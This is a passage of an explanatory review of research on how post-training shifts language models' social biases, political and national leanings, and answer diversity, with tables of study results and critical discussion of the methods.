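A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. To test explicit bias, the researchers replaced the tweets with words such as "Black" and "White". Both tests measure expressed bias because they use the model's output probabilities. However, a user would rarely notice the dialect effect in a single conversation.

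The main training data came from Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. The table shows how much DPO on these data changed personality trait scores, as a mean and standard deviation.

| Model | Change in dialect scores | Change in scores for named groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.175 ± 0.031 | −0.365 ± 0.232 |
| Llama 3 8B, with supervised fine-tuning first | 0.053 ± 0.005 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
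| Mistral 7B | 0.044 ± 0.003 | −0.116 ± 0.029 |

A change of 0.175 raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 19%, but the standard deviation is small, so most traits moved by a similar amount and the pattern among them hardly changed. Both before and after training, Llama 3 associated very favorable and very unfavorable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. The scores for named groups moved further and less evenly. Some of that movement may be noise, since those scores use only a few words for each racial group, while the dialect scores use thousands of tweets.

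Barnhart and colleagues tried two other training methods, two other preference datasets, and three passes of DPO over the data instead of one. They also translated about 75,000 of the training examples into African American English. None of these changes removed the overall pattern in the dialect scores. The formula for preference training predicts roughly this result when the reward doesn't depend on the user's dialect.

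Supervised fine-tuning beforehand reduced the later changes, and Barnhart and colleagues conclude that it makes existing biases harder to alter. They tested only one supervised dataset and one base model, so the effect may not hold for others.

The study also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so it may underestimate what full post-training can do. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had much heavier post-training, was still biased, but in a different way. Its pattern was flatter across traits, but it associated nearly all of them, good and bad, more strongly with Standard American English.

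### Gender minorities through the training stages

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues, 2024), an older study, can show at which stage of training a bias grew. It tested two sizes each of Llama and Pythia, two early families of open models, on 90,000 prompts that state a named person's gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid". The models continued the text, and a classifier judged whether each continuation portrayed the person positively, neutrally or negatively.

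The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the continuations were negative for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than for people with binary identities. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly one point.

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO only | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
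| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO widened the gap in three of the four models, although the preference data were meant to make the models helpful and harmless. Llama 13B started with the smallest gap, and almost all of its increase came in the supervised stage. Applying DPO directly to the base model narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, left it about the same in Llama 7B and widened it in Llama 13B.

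Ovalle and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the training data. They searched the three preference datasets for five terms, including "transgender" and "non binary", and found 1,305 examples. About 80% were in a dataset drawn from Reddit that includes debates about whether transgender athletes should compete. Supervised fine-tuning on such data uses only the preferred answers, so the model is not trained on the rejected answers that would show it what to avoid. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the models without those examples.

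The classifier also counts stories about discrimination as negative even when they are realistic or sympathetic, which is a weakness of the measure. Many of the negative continuations were about hardship. For example, the base version of Llama 13B continued a sentence about a proud bigender person by describing their transition, while the DPO version wrote that the person feared being fired. Stories about discrimination depart from equal treatment if they appear much more often for one group. Whether they depart from real-world frequencies depends on how common such discrimination is.

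A second test looked directly at what preference training had rewarded. Ovalle and colleagues took 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing sentences that differed only in the group they described. For each sentence, they calculated

ln(q(y) / p(y))

where p(y) is the probability of the sentence before DPO and q(y) its probability afterward. This is the reward that the training implies, up to a scaling factor. In Llama 13B with supervised fine-tuning first, the sentence about a gender-diverse group had the higher ratio in 91.5% of pairs. With no lean, the figure would be about 50%, and the smallest Pythia model with the same training came close to that, at 50.7%.

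This test measures a shift, so a high figure means that training favored one sentence over the other, not that the model is likely to write either. The ratio also covers the whole sentence, including the name of the group, so a model that had only become more likely to mention transgender people could score above 50%. Still, in both this test and the one on written continuations, Llama 13B was worse after both stages than after DPO alone.

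### More "unknown" answers across many models

Larger comparisons give a better idea of how common these effects are. Jeong and colleagues report BBQ scores for 12 pairs of a base model and its tuned version. On questions whose answer was missing from the text, eight of the 12 pairs had scores closer to zero after tuning, where zero means no lean toward or against stereotypes. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the clearest improvements, from 18.6 to 1.4. Gemma 3 4B went from −3.9 to 5.8, so its lean became slightly larger and changed direction. Llama 3.2 3B also got worse, and the other two barely changed. These scores average over several kinds of bias, so a model can score near zero and still lean substantially against a particular group.

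Much of the improvement came from the tuned models answering "unknown" more often. Jeong and colleagues looked at questions where the base model had named one of the two groups, and found that the tuned version switched to "unknown" on over 50% of them for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and on about 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. "Unknown" is the right answer to these questions, so the change is a real improvement.

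The tuned models were also consistently more accurate than the base models on questions where the text gives the answer. If tuning had only taught them to say "unknown", their accuracy on these questions should have fallen, so abstention can't be the whole explanation. They had probably also become better at reading the question and following the format.

Another benchmark, UnQover, asks models to choose between two groups and offers no "unknown" option. On this benchmark, the tuned models leaned toward stereotypes again, especially the small ones. The result is useful evidence about tasks that force a choice, but it can exaggerate a weak preference, because a model that slightly favors one option may pick it almost every time at a low sampling temperature.

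Jeong and colleagues also compared the activations of base and tuned models by measuring how similarly two models arrange the same prompts, with 1 meaning identical arrangements. For five pairs, corresponding layers scored between 0.94 and 0.99. They take this as a sign that stereotypes remain inside the tuned models. But the measure covers everything the models represent about the prompts, so it could stay high even if the associations with gender or race changed a lot. The test by Bouchouchi and colleagues is more direct because it isolates gender.

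Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the gender stereotypes encoded in three models with those in the models' outputs. The models were BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. Encoded stereotypes matched those in the outputs most closely in the chat version, with a correlation of 0.55. Post-training therefore doesn't always separate what a model encodes from what it writes. If it mainly stopped models from expressing the stereotypes they encode, the match should be weaker in chat models than in base models.

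### Negative stereotypes, positive stereotypes and refusals

Models can also treat groups unequally by refusing some stereotypes and completing others. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models with about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias. In one task, the model fills in a blank by choosing from a list of groups. For example, it chooses among several Indian castes to complete "The ____ person was considered pure and sacred". Other prompts use negative descriptions, such as "polluted". The table shows the average refusal rate across the seven models.

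| Kind of bias | Refusals, negative description | Refusals, positive description |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Political affiliation | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Religion | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Health | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Country | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Gender | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Accent | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Social class | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In every category, the models refused prompts with negative descriptions more often than prompts with positive ones, but they refused only a small share of either kind. When they answered, they almost always chose the stereotypical group. A positive choice can still express a ranking, because picking Brahmins as the "pure" caste implies that other castes are less pure. A test that used only negative descriptions would miss such rankings.

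That last result is hard to interpret. The prompt's instruction is to choose the "most contextually logical" option, so a stereotyped answer may reflect knowledge of the stereotype rather than endorsement of it. The difference in refusals is better evidence because the positive and negative prompts use the same instruction.

Kumar and colleagues argue more broadly that safety training teaches models to suppress bias in explicit tests, such as being asked which of two people should lead a committee, while leaving it intact in implicit tasks, such as completing a sentence. Their data can't establish this, because they tested only finished models, not versions from before safety training. They use xAI's Grok 4.1 as an example of a less aligned model because it stereotypes heavily in most tasks and rarely refuses. But Grok comes from a different company, so safety training is only one of many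 possible reasons for the difference.

The results also fit the argument poorly. The stereotype scores in the table are the share of answered prompts where the model made the stereotypical choice. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The explicit average covers two tasks, including decision making, and the implicit average covers four.

| Model | Decision making | Explicit average | Implicit average |
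|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The explicit averages are higher in four of the seven models, whereas they would be lower if safety training suppressed bias in explicit tests. On decision making, the most explicit task, the models chose the stereotypical option in at least 91% of the answers they gave.

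Kumar and colleagues reply that the suppression takes the form of refusals, which the stereotype score leaves out. The models did refuse more often on decision making (16.1%) than on sentence completion (9.7%). This supports the narrower claim that obvious tests of bias draw somewhat more refusals, but it doesn't show that the models resist stereotypes when they answer. The decision-making prompts also require a one-word choice between two groups, so a model can't reject the premise without breaking the format.

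The decision-making scores also cover only part of the test. The task had 2,478 prompts, but the score for Grok without reasoning comes from 366 answers. Grok refused few prompts, so refusals can't explain most of the missing responses. The answers that the researchers could score may differ from the rest.

The study also finds more stereotyping on subjects with fewer published benchmarks, such as caste, and suggests that developers neglect stereotypes that nobody measures. In one exception, GPT-5.4 mini stereotyped more on gender, which has eight benchmarks by the paper's count, than on accents, which have one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that having fewer benchmarks causes more stereotyping.

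All the authors work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that standard tests miss problems. That isn't evidence against their numbers. They conclude that the same model can look unbiased or extremely biased depending on the task, and this holds up well without any claim about training. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.15 when it chose how a story should continue and 0.99 when it filled in blanks. The paper classes both tasks as implicit, so its distinction between explicit and implicit tasks doesn't explain the gap.

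### What encoded bias means for users

Evidence that a model encodes an association isn't enough to establish a distortion, because a reference standard such as equal treatment applies to outputs. Users see only those outputs, so an encoded association affects them only if it changes an answer. Some associations are also necessary for accuracy, since a model that didn't connect nursing with women could not correctly answer that most nurses are women.

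Encoded bias matters more as a warning about untested tasks. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that the associations remained after fine-tuning, and that the model's bedtime stories were still biased. Someone who uses the tuned model only for language exercises might never notice the bias, but a children's publisher using it to write stories would get much the same stereotypes as before the fine-tuning.

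Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for such problems directly. *Silenced Biases* describes a test that changes the activations to make a model refuse less, which exposes preferences that its refusals would otherwise hide. An auditor with only a chat interface can't do this, but if a model answers "unknown" on BBQ, the auditor can look for the same preferences by asking it for stories, writing to it in different dialects or giving it a choice without an "unknown" option. For the publisher, a few hundred bedtime stories written by the model would be better evidence than a good score on any multiple-choice benchmark.

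## Evidence on political and national leanings

Post-training can also change which country or party a model's answers favor. In published comparisons, most base models score near the middle, while many of their chat versions lean to one side. These results show when a leaning becomes visible, but they are weaker evidence of where it comes from, because a model can score in the middle and still have a preference.

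### Choosing between two countries

Bladon and Bent gave seven pairs of base and chat models short descriptions of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. They tried 28 pairs of countries, put each country in both roles, and repeated the test in English, French and Chinese. They kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually changed their answer between the two questions, because a model that names the same country both times isn't showing a preference.

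The score for China is the average log-odds of the answer that favors China, counting only the two possible answers. This formula turns a score s back into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In English, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model, which is not clearly different from zero, and +2.91 as a chat model. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 46% and 95% of favoring China, so the odds rose by a factor of e^3.06, or about 21. The 18-fold shift reported in the paper's abstract is e^2.91, which compares the chat model with even odds instead of with its own base model.

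The table shows the English results for all seven chat models. The last column comes from a second test, in which each model wrote 60 answers and explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing.

| Chat model | Developer | Score for China | As a probability | Written answers choosing China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI, France | −2.77 | 6% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta, US | −0.96 | 28% | 50% |
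| Gemma 4 8B | Google, US | −1.01 | 27% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba, China | +2.91 | 95% | 52% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan, China | +0.17 | 54% | 44% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI, China | −0.72 | 33% | 49% |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI, China | −0.10 | 48% | 47% |

Post-training raised the score for China in three of the four Chinese models, by 3.06 in Qwen, 1.36 in GLM and 0.42 in Baichuan. It lowered the score by 0.25 in Yi and by 0.72 to 2.04 in the three Western models. Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven models moved toward their developer's country or region.

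The evidence for that pattern is suggestive but not firm. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032. The six include GLM, whose base version may already have had instruction training. Without GLM, the split is five to one, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time.

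For the Western models, "toward home" in practice means away from China. Mistral is a French company, but its chat model scored −1.46 for France when prompted in English, a probability of 19%. It favored France only when prompted in French, with a score of +0.45, or 61%. The change between languages is uncertain because the model put only 9% of its probability on the two answers together in English, compared with 60% in French.

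Prompting in Chinese also had mixed effects. It raised the score for China in five of the seven chat models, but the base models' scores moved the same way, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Qwen's score for China was highest in English and fell to 1.92 in Chinese and 0.89 in French.

Qwen is the one clear case of a chat model that favors its developer's country, and this result held up well in further checks. Removing the opening sentence of the chat models' prompts, which said that both sides had valid perspectives, or adding it for the base model, made little difference. Qwen's lean was strongest against Japan and the United States, with scores above 4, and weakest against Indonesia, at 0.78. Qwen also favored an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", and disfavored one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland", so memorized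 facts about China's conduct can't fully explain the lean. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible lowered Qwen's score on the "more justifiably" question from 3.09 to 1.37, which still means a probability of about 80%.

Yet Qwen chose China in only about half of its written answers. With 60 answers, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true share could be somewhat higher but is very unlikely to be near 95%. When Qwen committed to a letter, its score was still +0.84, or 70%. The 95% figure therefore describes a forced one-letter answer and would poorly predict what a user sees after asking Qwen to explain a dispute.

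### Left and right

Studies of left–right leanings have found a more uniform shift. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested 11 models on 89 political statements. They presented each statement in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning. They combined these with ten ways of asking for a response and ran every combination three times, which produced 88,110 responses. A smaller model then labeled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The score is

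(R − L) / 2

where R is the share of responses that agree with right-wing statements minus the share that disagree, and L is the same figure for left-wing statements. It runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

The base models from three families, Falcon, Llama and Mistral, all scored around zero. Instruction-tuned models from the same families scored clearly to the left, and none of the 11 models scored clearly to the right. GPT-4 scored fairly close to the center, so a finished model doesn't have to end up far to the left.

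The questionnaire affects how large the lean appears. Many studies use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with little documentation of how its authors chose or tested the questions. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) found in *The Hidden Bias* that all eight finished models they tested were economically left-leaning and socially libertarian on this quiz. Faulborn and colleagues used both the quiz and questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and found that the quiz exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5. On public assistance, GPT-3.5 gave one answer that counts as right-wing and one that counts as left-wing. It agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and also that the government should do more to make sure everyone is provided for.

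Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the quiz to seven tuned models in 14 languages. Larger models generally gave more left-libertarian answers, especially in English, but answers in Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian often did not follow this trend. An auditor who tests only in English could overstate the lean that users see in other languages.

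*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed models on the same scale as American voters. Each model was asked to answer 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, as a US voter. On the 2022 questions, the average strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. For three model families, the study tested both the base and tuned versions. The table shows how many points further left the tuned version was.

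| Model | 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The tuned versions all scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to the average strong Democrat. Two of the base models were near the center, but Llama's base version scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, so more than half of its final lean on those questions was present before post-training.

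These results measure models' leanings against a population's opinions, and they change depending on which population is used. All the finished models in the study were on the Democratic side when compared with voters, but they were spread across most of the range between the two parties when compared with members of Congress on 1,221 bills. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted on bills and among the most liberal when it answered as a voter.

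### What a score near the center means

A base model can score near the center without having balanced views. For example, three hypothetical models could all score about zero on the test by Faulborn and colleagues. The first agrees with every statement, including the reversed ones, so R and L are both 1. The second answers at random, so both are about 0. Only the third has a stable mix of views. It consistently takes left-wing positions on half the issues and right-wing positions on the other half, so R and L are again both about 0.

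The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned strongly right when the prompt said "Please respond to the provided statement" and moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion. The base models' scores also had wide intervals, because many of their responses were unrelated to the statement or too unclear to label with confidence.

Aldahoul and colleagues tested four base models but excluded one that always picked the first option. The other three were steadier. Their most common answer stayed the same on more than 85% of questions when the researchers reversed the order of the options, compared with about half for a model that answers at random. But a model that supported every proposal would also pass this check, and it could still score near the center because some of the proposals are liberal and others conservative. Reversing the meaning of the questions would be a harder test.

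Aldahoul and colleagues also report that post-training made the models' positions much more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance. If a model gives conservative answers to a share c of the questions, the variance is

4c(1 − c)

An even mix gives a variance of 1. The median voter's variance was 0.79, equivalent to a split of about 73 to 27, and the base models were at least as mixed. After tuning, the models averaged 0.60, or about 82 to 18, almost the same as strong partisans.

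However, this variance depends only on the split between liberal and conservative answers, so it must fall when a model moves away from an even mix. The lower variance is largely another measure of the leftward shift and adds little evidence that the tuned models hold more coherent positions. To show greater coherence, researchers would need to check whether each model keeps the same position when a question changes form.

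The base models' scores near the center therefore reflect at least two things, unstable answers and positions that offset each other, and the published data don't show how much each contributes. The tuned models' scores are easier to interpret because, in tests by Faulborn and colleagues, these models stayed on the left when questions were asked in different ways, although GPT-3.5's score varied a good deal.

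### Whether the leaning comes from the training text

The usual explanation for these leanings is that models inherit them from their pretraining text. Comparing finished models can't test this explanation. For example, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 and the Russian model GigaChat sometimes favored one country more strongly than GPT-4o mini did, but these models differ in both pretraining and post-training.

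More direct evidence comes from two 2023 studies. One, by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, found that the political slant of the pretraining text predicted how models later behaved on contested topics, according to Bladon and Bent. The other, by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compared models with US opinion surveys. Gurgurov and colleagues report that in this study base models leaned conservative and models trained on human feedback moved left. The newer studies also found a leftward shift, but from a neutral starting point.

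Comparing a base model with its chat version holds the pretraining text constant. Qwen's two versions clearly lean differently, so that text alone doesn't determine the model's answers. Qwen's base version put 99.8% of its probability on the two answer letters, so a failure to follow the format doesn't explain its neutral score.

But a model can follow the format without using the content of the question. Suppose Qwen's base version had learned favorable associations with China but chose between the letters almost at random. If post-training then taught it to answer the question, those associations would have begun to affect its choice, and the scores would look the same as if post-training had created the preference. Bladon and Bent think the Qwen result points toward a new preference, but accept that they can't rule out the alternative in general.

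The result with invented countries suggests that both pretraining and post-training may contribute. A name like "Zhaodong" is unlikely to have been common in the post-training data, so the model probably learned to associate such names with China in pretraining, even if it learned to favor them in post-training. Asking the base model factual questions in the same two-letter format would be a useful control. If it answered those correctly, its neutral score on the disputes would be more convincing.

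The paired comparisons also can't show which part of post-training was responsible or whether the developer intended the result. Bladon and Bent note that training for helpfulness, harmlessness or better-judged refusals could change preferences between countries as a side effect. These studies support the conclusion that post-training as a whole often changes a model's political answers. They don't show that safety fine-tuning moves models to the left or makes them more favorable to the developer's country, because none of them retrained a model without its safety examples.

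### Survey answers and ordinary use

Because most people don't use chatbots to fill in questionnaires, Aldahoul and colleagues had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. When the model was told to argue for one side, participants' views moved more than 10 percentage points further in that direction than after ordinary conversations. Without such an instruction, the model had no detectable effect, and the result ruled out any effect the researchers had decided in advance would be large enough to matter.

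A model that answers surveys like a strong Democrat therefore doesn't necessarily persuade its users to agree. Each participant's exposure was brief, so the experiment is less informative about people who use the same model every day. It also measured only persuasion, and a slanted summary of a bill could mislead readers about what the bill does without changing their opinion of the policy.

Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias when popular models discussed contentious topics. Prompting the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted. These perceptions are good evidence of what users expect, but they can't show whether a particular answer was inaccurate.

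An auditor learns most by testing the task people will use the model for, as the Dutch data protection authority did with voting advice. A survey score can help the auditor choose which topics to test, but a model that refuses to give an opinion may still write a one-sided summary.

### What developers test

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests that are closer to ordinary use. These tests measure how a model handles political requests, not where it falls between left and right, so a model could do well on them and still lean to one side in a survey.

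OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
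- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

Among the older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero, so a small positive score isn't necessarily a fault.

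OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those about recipes and code, show signs of political bias. If only one response in 1,000 concerned politics, a rate of 0.01% would mean bias in one political response out of ten. An auditor would need the rate among political responses to judge how well the model handles them.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses equal treatment as its standard. It compares answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair approaches the same topic from opposing political sides, for example by asking for an essay in favor of each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported, whether each acknowledges opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses. A dash in the table means that the article's text gives no figure.

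| Model | Even-handed pairs | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The differences among the top four are too small to matter. The lower scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Companies that build products on Claude can leave those instructions out, so their users may see different behavior.

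Anthropic graded its own model, so the results could reflect favoritism. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, more than the 85% agreement that Anthropic found among people in a similar task. This makes favoritism less likely, though two models can make the same mistakes. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's 66% score therefore depends partly on how the grader treats such answers.

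Newer Claude models have similar results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also names three outside organizations that are reviewing how the models handle political conversations and free expression. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also has a section on political even-handedness.

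Survey tests and essay tests can give different results for the same model. In the voter survey used by Aldahoul and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 was one of the most conservative models, yet its answers were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat's. A model with that lean can also write equally good essays for both parties, while a model with centrist survey answers could write a much better essay for one side.

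Anthropic trains its models directly for even-handedness, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written traits. One trait is to respond so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. The published scores cover only finished models, so they don't show how well this training works. To measure its effect, Anthropic would have to run the same prompts, with the same system prompt, on versions from before and after the training.

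## Evidence on the narrowing of the range of answers

Narrowing makes a model's answers more alike, whereas a political leaning moves them toward one side. Narrowing can happen even when every answer is good on its own.

### Why good answers can add up to a distortion

Suppose 60% of librarians would recommend mystery novel A to a reader, 25% would recommend B and 15% would recommend C. A model that always recommends A gives each user a good recommendation. But if 1,000 people ask the model, none of them hears about C, whereas about 150 would if each asked a librarian. An auditor who grades answers one at a time will miss this loss, because it only shows up across many answers.

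If a question has one right answer, the model should give it every time. For questions with many valid answers, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats lost variety as a form of miscalibration and argues that a model should spread its probability over several good answers. Requiring equal shares would be too strict, because people also favor some answers over others, so the distribution of human answers is usually a better standard.

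Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools, and in 28 of the 96 categories one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The one-word limit doesn't explain the result for trees, since oak's share was also 95% without it. The models also don't simply repeat common words, since "serendipity" ranked 113th in ordinary-text frequency among the 122 words they chose.

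People's answers also cluster, but less than the models' do. Parikh had data on human answers for 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. The models come from more than twenty developers, so switching to another company's product would restore little of the missing variety.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tracked how Olmo 3's outputs lost variety during training. They compared three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think line, which reasons before answering, and the Instruct line both go through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The third line, RL-Zero, has six versions, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model using different rewards.

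Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which include summaries, code, mathematics, stories and conversations about contested topics. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. The main measure of variety was the average embedding distance between the 16 answers to each prompt. For the Think models, this comparison excluded the reasoning and used only the final answers. The table shows how much variety each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

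| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The number of distinct answers in a sample, as measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models.

Preference training reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line, although the method was the same. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the Think model had little variety left to lose by then. They attribute its steep early loss to the supervised data, in which two related models generated the Think answers, while the Instruct answers came from more sources.

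That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. The Instruct line starts from a Think checkpoint, so it began with the 62% loss and then recovered part of it. The 38% loss is the net result of both rounds of training, and the study doesn't show how much variety the Instruct data would remove from a base model.

The largest loss in both lines came before preference training, so the raters' preference for typical text can't be the main cause here. Parikh also found, in three open training pipelines, that supervised fine-tuning was the largest single step toward the answers most models give. However, on the measure Jang and colleagues used, OLMo 2 moved about as far in preference training as in supervised fine-tuning. An auditor therefore can't assume that the same stage is responsible in every model.

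Some narrowing also happens before any post-training. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found that the outputs of models such as Pythia and GPT-Neo were consistently less varied than the public text the models were trained on. Post-training usually narrows the range further. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than their tuned versions did in every pair tested.

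### Where the loss was largest

The Olmo 3 results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. This table gives the share of the base model's variety that the finished models retained on seven of the 15 tasks.

| Task | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about values and contested topics (PRISM) | 22% | 22% | 95% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 20% | 18% | 94% |
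| Questions that invite a common misconception (TruthfulQA) | 21% | 33% | 99% |
| Short stories (WritingPrompts) | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| Requests from real users (WildBench) | 52% | 35% | 89% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Geometry problems | 62% | 51% | 92% |

Karouzos and colleagues are most concerned about prompts that involve values, where a narrow range of answers could impose one perspective on questions that people legitimately disagree about. The 78% loss on PRISM supports this concern, but steep losses are not specific to questions about values, since news summaries lost slightly more. WildBench, which the study also classes as a test of value pluralism, lost only 48% in the Think line.

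The embeddings also don't show which views disappeared. A second measure used a model that classifies whether one statement implies or contradicts another. On PRISM, the Think model's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's agreed slightly more. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect several viewpoints or inconsistency. Sorting the answers by the position they take would show which it is.

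Stories are the clearest example of how better answers can come with less variety. Sixteen stories from the base model contained about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. GPT-4.1 mini, used as the judge, rated the finished models' stories better than the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The finished models are therefore the better choice for a single story, but a thousand stories from them will include many that resemble each other. RL-Zero kept all the base model's variety, but its stories were no better.

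### Wrong answers removed and correct answers lost

To separate the removal of wrong answers from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that a program can check. They measured variety among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. If training had removed nothing but errors, the variety among correct answers would stay the same. The share of the loss that counts as real narrowing is

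(C₀ − C₁) / (A₀ − A₁)

where A is the variety among all answers, C is the variety among correct answers, and 0 and 1 mark the base model and the finished model. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, A fell from 0.291 to 0.069 in the Instruct line and C fell from 0.196 to 0.058. The share is 0.138 / 0.222, or 62%.

| Task | Real narrowing, calculated from the Instruct scores | Real narrowing, according to the paper's text |
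|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 10% | Less than 10% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 62% | 38% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 60% to 70% | 57% to 64% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 91% | 83% |

The two columns roughly agree except on MBPP. The 38% in the text and the 62% add up to 100%, so the 38% is probably the share of the loss due to removed errors. If so, most of the loss on MBPP was real narrowing.

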